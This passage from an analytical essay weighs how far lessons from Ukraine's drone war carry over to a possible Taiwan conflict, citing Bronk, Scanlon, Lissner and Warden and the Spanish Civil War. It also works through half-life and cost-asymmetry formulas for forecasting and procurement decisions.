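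Military tasks divide in a similar way. A drone either hits the truck or misses it, and the video shows which, so engineers can train on thousands of clear results. It may take weeks to learn whether a plan for a brigade was good, and nobody sees how the rejected plans would have gone. METR's tasks are also very different from using a cheap chip to interpret a blurred picture taken in the rain. The time horizon is better evidence of how fast engineers will be able to rewrite a drone's software than of how well the drone will interpret its camera images.

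So the source of a limit matters more to a forecaster than its size.

| Limit reported in 2026 | Where it comes from | How soon it may expire |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance locks on only to targets that stand out | Models, chips and cameras | Perhaps within a year or two |
| Software cannot tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one | Training video from poor cameras | As fast as armies replace cameras and label new video |
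| Crews avoid a gun turret's autonomous mode | Training data that Russia keeps making obsolete | May return with each new Russian drone |
| An analyst's note about the Minab school never reached the targeting staff | Unconnected databases | Years |
| Few headquarters have officers who know a planning model's limits | Training | Years |

A forecaster can give each limit a half-life, the time after which it is as likely as not to have gone. If the half-life is h years, the chance that the limit still holds after t years is 0.5^(t ÷ h). Suppose a limit of the models has a half-life of one year and a limit of the organisation five. For a war four years away, the chances are

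0.5^4 ≈ 6 per cent and 0.5^(4 ÷ 5) ≈ 57 per cent.

The half-lives are guesses, but a 2026 report that an army's databases don't exchange data is probably a better guide to 2030 than a report that its software misses camouflaged tanks.

Faster progress makes an AI weapon more likely to work, but it also helps the opponent, who can use the same models to find drones, aim guns at them and work out which camouflage confuses them. In the Taiwan example, P(real) should rise over time, but P(not countered) may fall by as much, so the overall forecast may not rise.

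### Does Ukraine apply to the Pacific?

Most of the disagreement about the Taiwan forecast concerns the middle factor, whether the conditions match. In *America's Drone Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), RUSI airpower specialist Justin Bronk argues that for American forces they mostly do not. Small drones dominate in Ukraine because neither side controls the air, artillery ammunition ran short, and thin lines of infantry face each other along more than 600 miles of front. Even there, he thinks Ukraine has lost strongholds such as Chasiv Yar mainly because of glide bombs, not drones. Russian jets release these bombs, which weigh 500 to 3,000 kilograms, from more than 40 miles behind the front.

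A war with China would be fought mainly with aircraft, ships and missiles across thousands of miles of ocean. The longest-ranged FPV drones in common use fly about 15 miles. A drone able to accompany fighters may cost $20–30 million, too much for any military to expend thousands of them. Despite China's drone industry, its armed forces are investing in crewed aircraft, warships and missiles. Bronk expects China to have about 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters by 2030, and fears that the United States will lose its remaining edge if it spends too much on drones.

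Others share much of this view. One writer in War on the Rocks expects drones to play a central role in a war over Taiwan but says they will need more range, better sensors and more autonomy than Ukraine's. Another essay in Foreign Affairs adds that cheap drones cannot penetrate China's air defences. CNAS (2024) found that all sides could use drones extensively, but that the distances put the United States at a considerable disadvantage. It also cited Ukraine as a warning, because the country's inventiveness had not let it match Russia's drone production. For similar reasons, The Diplomat's *Is the US Military Learning the Wrong Lessons About Drones?* (2024) doubted the Pentagon's plan to field thousands of expendable drones within two years.

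Sam Scanlon, a former bomb-disposal officer in the US Army, calls the war in Ukraine "a laboratory of applied adaptation" in an article for the Modern War Institute. He rejects both the view that it shows the future and the view that it is irrelevant. His examples go well beyond FPV drones. In May 2025 Ukrainian uncrewed boats armed with air-to-air missiles shot down two Russian Su-30 fighters. Long-range drones costing $20,000 to $50,000 put an estimated 10 to 17 per cent of Russia's oil-refining capacity out of action within weeks. He proposes testing such systems by how much they cost to achieve a given effect and how well they resist jamming. He also cites public wargames in which the United States used up key munitions in three or four weeks of war with a major power, which is a reason to want cheaper weapons alongside expensive ones.

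Bronk and Scanlon are partly answering different questions. Bronk accepts that Taiwan could benefit from hundreds of thousands or even millions of small drones against troops on its beaches, and that it needs ways to stop Chinese ones. He objects to the United States Air Force and Navy building their plans around small drones. Much of the disagreement disappears when each lesson is considered separately.

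| Lesson from Ukraine | Taiwan defending its coast | American forces flying from Guam |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drones destroy vehicles near the front | Probably applies, if crews and stocks survive | Does not apply: far out of range |
| Defenders need cheap interceptors against cheap drones | Applies | Applies at island bases, but not against ballistic missiles |
| Uncrewed boats can drive warships from a coast | Probably applies | Depends on range and on who launches them |
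| Missile stocks run down faster than factories refill them | Applies | Applies, probably more strongly |

The British debate about bomber escorts in Spain is a useful precedent, because Dowding used a real difference in distance to dismiss a sound lesson. Pacific distances are also a real difference, but they affect the lesson about FPV drones far more than the lesson about interceptors. Modern War Institute's *The Menace of Misunderstanding* opens with a sense of déjà vu at the breathless commentary on drones. Dismissals of the drone lessons may seem just as familiar to anyone who has read the arguments about Spain.

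Spain also suggests that the lessons observers draw depend on when they were there. Wintringham, who left in 1937, and Miksche, who left in 1939, took away different views of the tank. Someone who left Ukraine in the spring of 2022 would have recommended the TB2, and someone who left in 2024 would have recommended small radio-controlled drones, just as fibre-optic cables and terminal guidance were about to change them. Unlike the war in Spain, the war in Ukraine was still going on in late 2026, so armies, including China's, can keep correcting the lessons they took from it.

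Rebecca Lissner and John Warden, both former White House national security officials, think this attention to weapons misses the more important lessons. In *Ukraine and the New Way of War* (2026), they draw four: an enemy might really use nuclear weapons, long conventional wars are still possible between nuclear powers, the limits each side respects emerge from bargaining during the war, and allies will disagree about risk. For the third, they point to how American help grew. Washington sent shorter-range missiles before longer-range ones, and supported strikes on occupied Crimea before strikes inside Russia. Russia had threatened to respond to many such steps but mostly did not.

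These lessons are about how wars go, the kind that has transferred worst. They are also hard to prove wrong as worded, because a long war "remains possible" even if the next one lasts a week. Lawfare makes a more specific claim: Russia in 2022 and the United States and Israel in 2026 both failed to win quickly by striking at the enemy's leaders, so China should not count on doing so in Taiwan. It adds that Iran had prepared for such a war for decades, and cautions Taiwan against taking comfort from the comparison.

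The political lessons still affect the drone forecast. Lissner and Warden want the United States to be ready to strike selected targets on the Chinese mainland, but to limit the intensity of those strikes to avoid provoking large-scale retaliation. If the United States followed that advice, China might be able to keep launching drones and supplying a landing from its own ports, somewhat as Russia has used bases that Ukraine's partners were slow to let Ukraine hit.

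Some people think Ukraine's capacity to adapt is the real lesson, but "adapt quickly" is good advice in any war. It becomes a forecast only when someone says what adaptation requires. Parts and weapons have reached Ukraine throughout the war across its land borders with friendly states, whereas Taiwan is an island that China could blockade. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Translating Ukraine Lessons for the Pacific Theatre* says Japan, Taiwan and the United States have already built Ukraine's lessons into their security plans, but a workshop that redesigns its drones every few weeks needs a steady supply of motors and chips. If Taiwan's workshops could not get them, its drones would stay roughly as they were on the first day of the war while China's improved.

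### Which mistake costs more

A 24 per cent forecast can be a good reason to buy something and a bad reason to buy something else. Let C be the loss from buying a thing that turns out not to work, and L the loss from lacking a thing that would have worked. Buying makes sense when the probability p exceeds

C ÷ (C + L).

Terminal guidance is cheap. At $70 each, 100,000 modules cost $7 million, less than two Patriot interceptors. If lacking them would do twenty times as much harm as wasting the money, buying them is justified when the probability of needing them exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 per cent. A forecast of 24 per cent is well above that. If cancelling fighters to pay for drones would, when wrong, do three times as much harm as keeping the fighters unnecessarily, the probability that they are unnecessary has to exceed 75 per cent.

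Overestimating a new weapon does the most harm when it leads a country to give up something slow to replace. The next American fighter, the F-47, is not due in service until the early 2030s, so if the United States gave it up in 2026, it could not get it back in a crisis. Drones are quicker to build. Ukraine built a mass FPV drone industry in about three years of war, so a country that underestimated them could catch up if the war lasted long enough.

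Underestimating a new weapon does the most harm when the war may be over, or the damage done, before a country can catch up. The Gulf states were looking for cheap defences against Shaheds while already under attack from them. Taiwan could face a landing and a blockade in the same week. The United States has time to wait for better evidence about small drones, but Taiwan would have to fight with the drones and crews it had on the first day.
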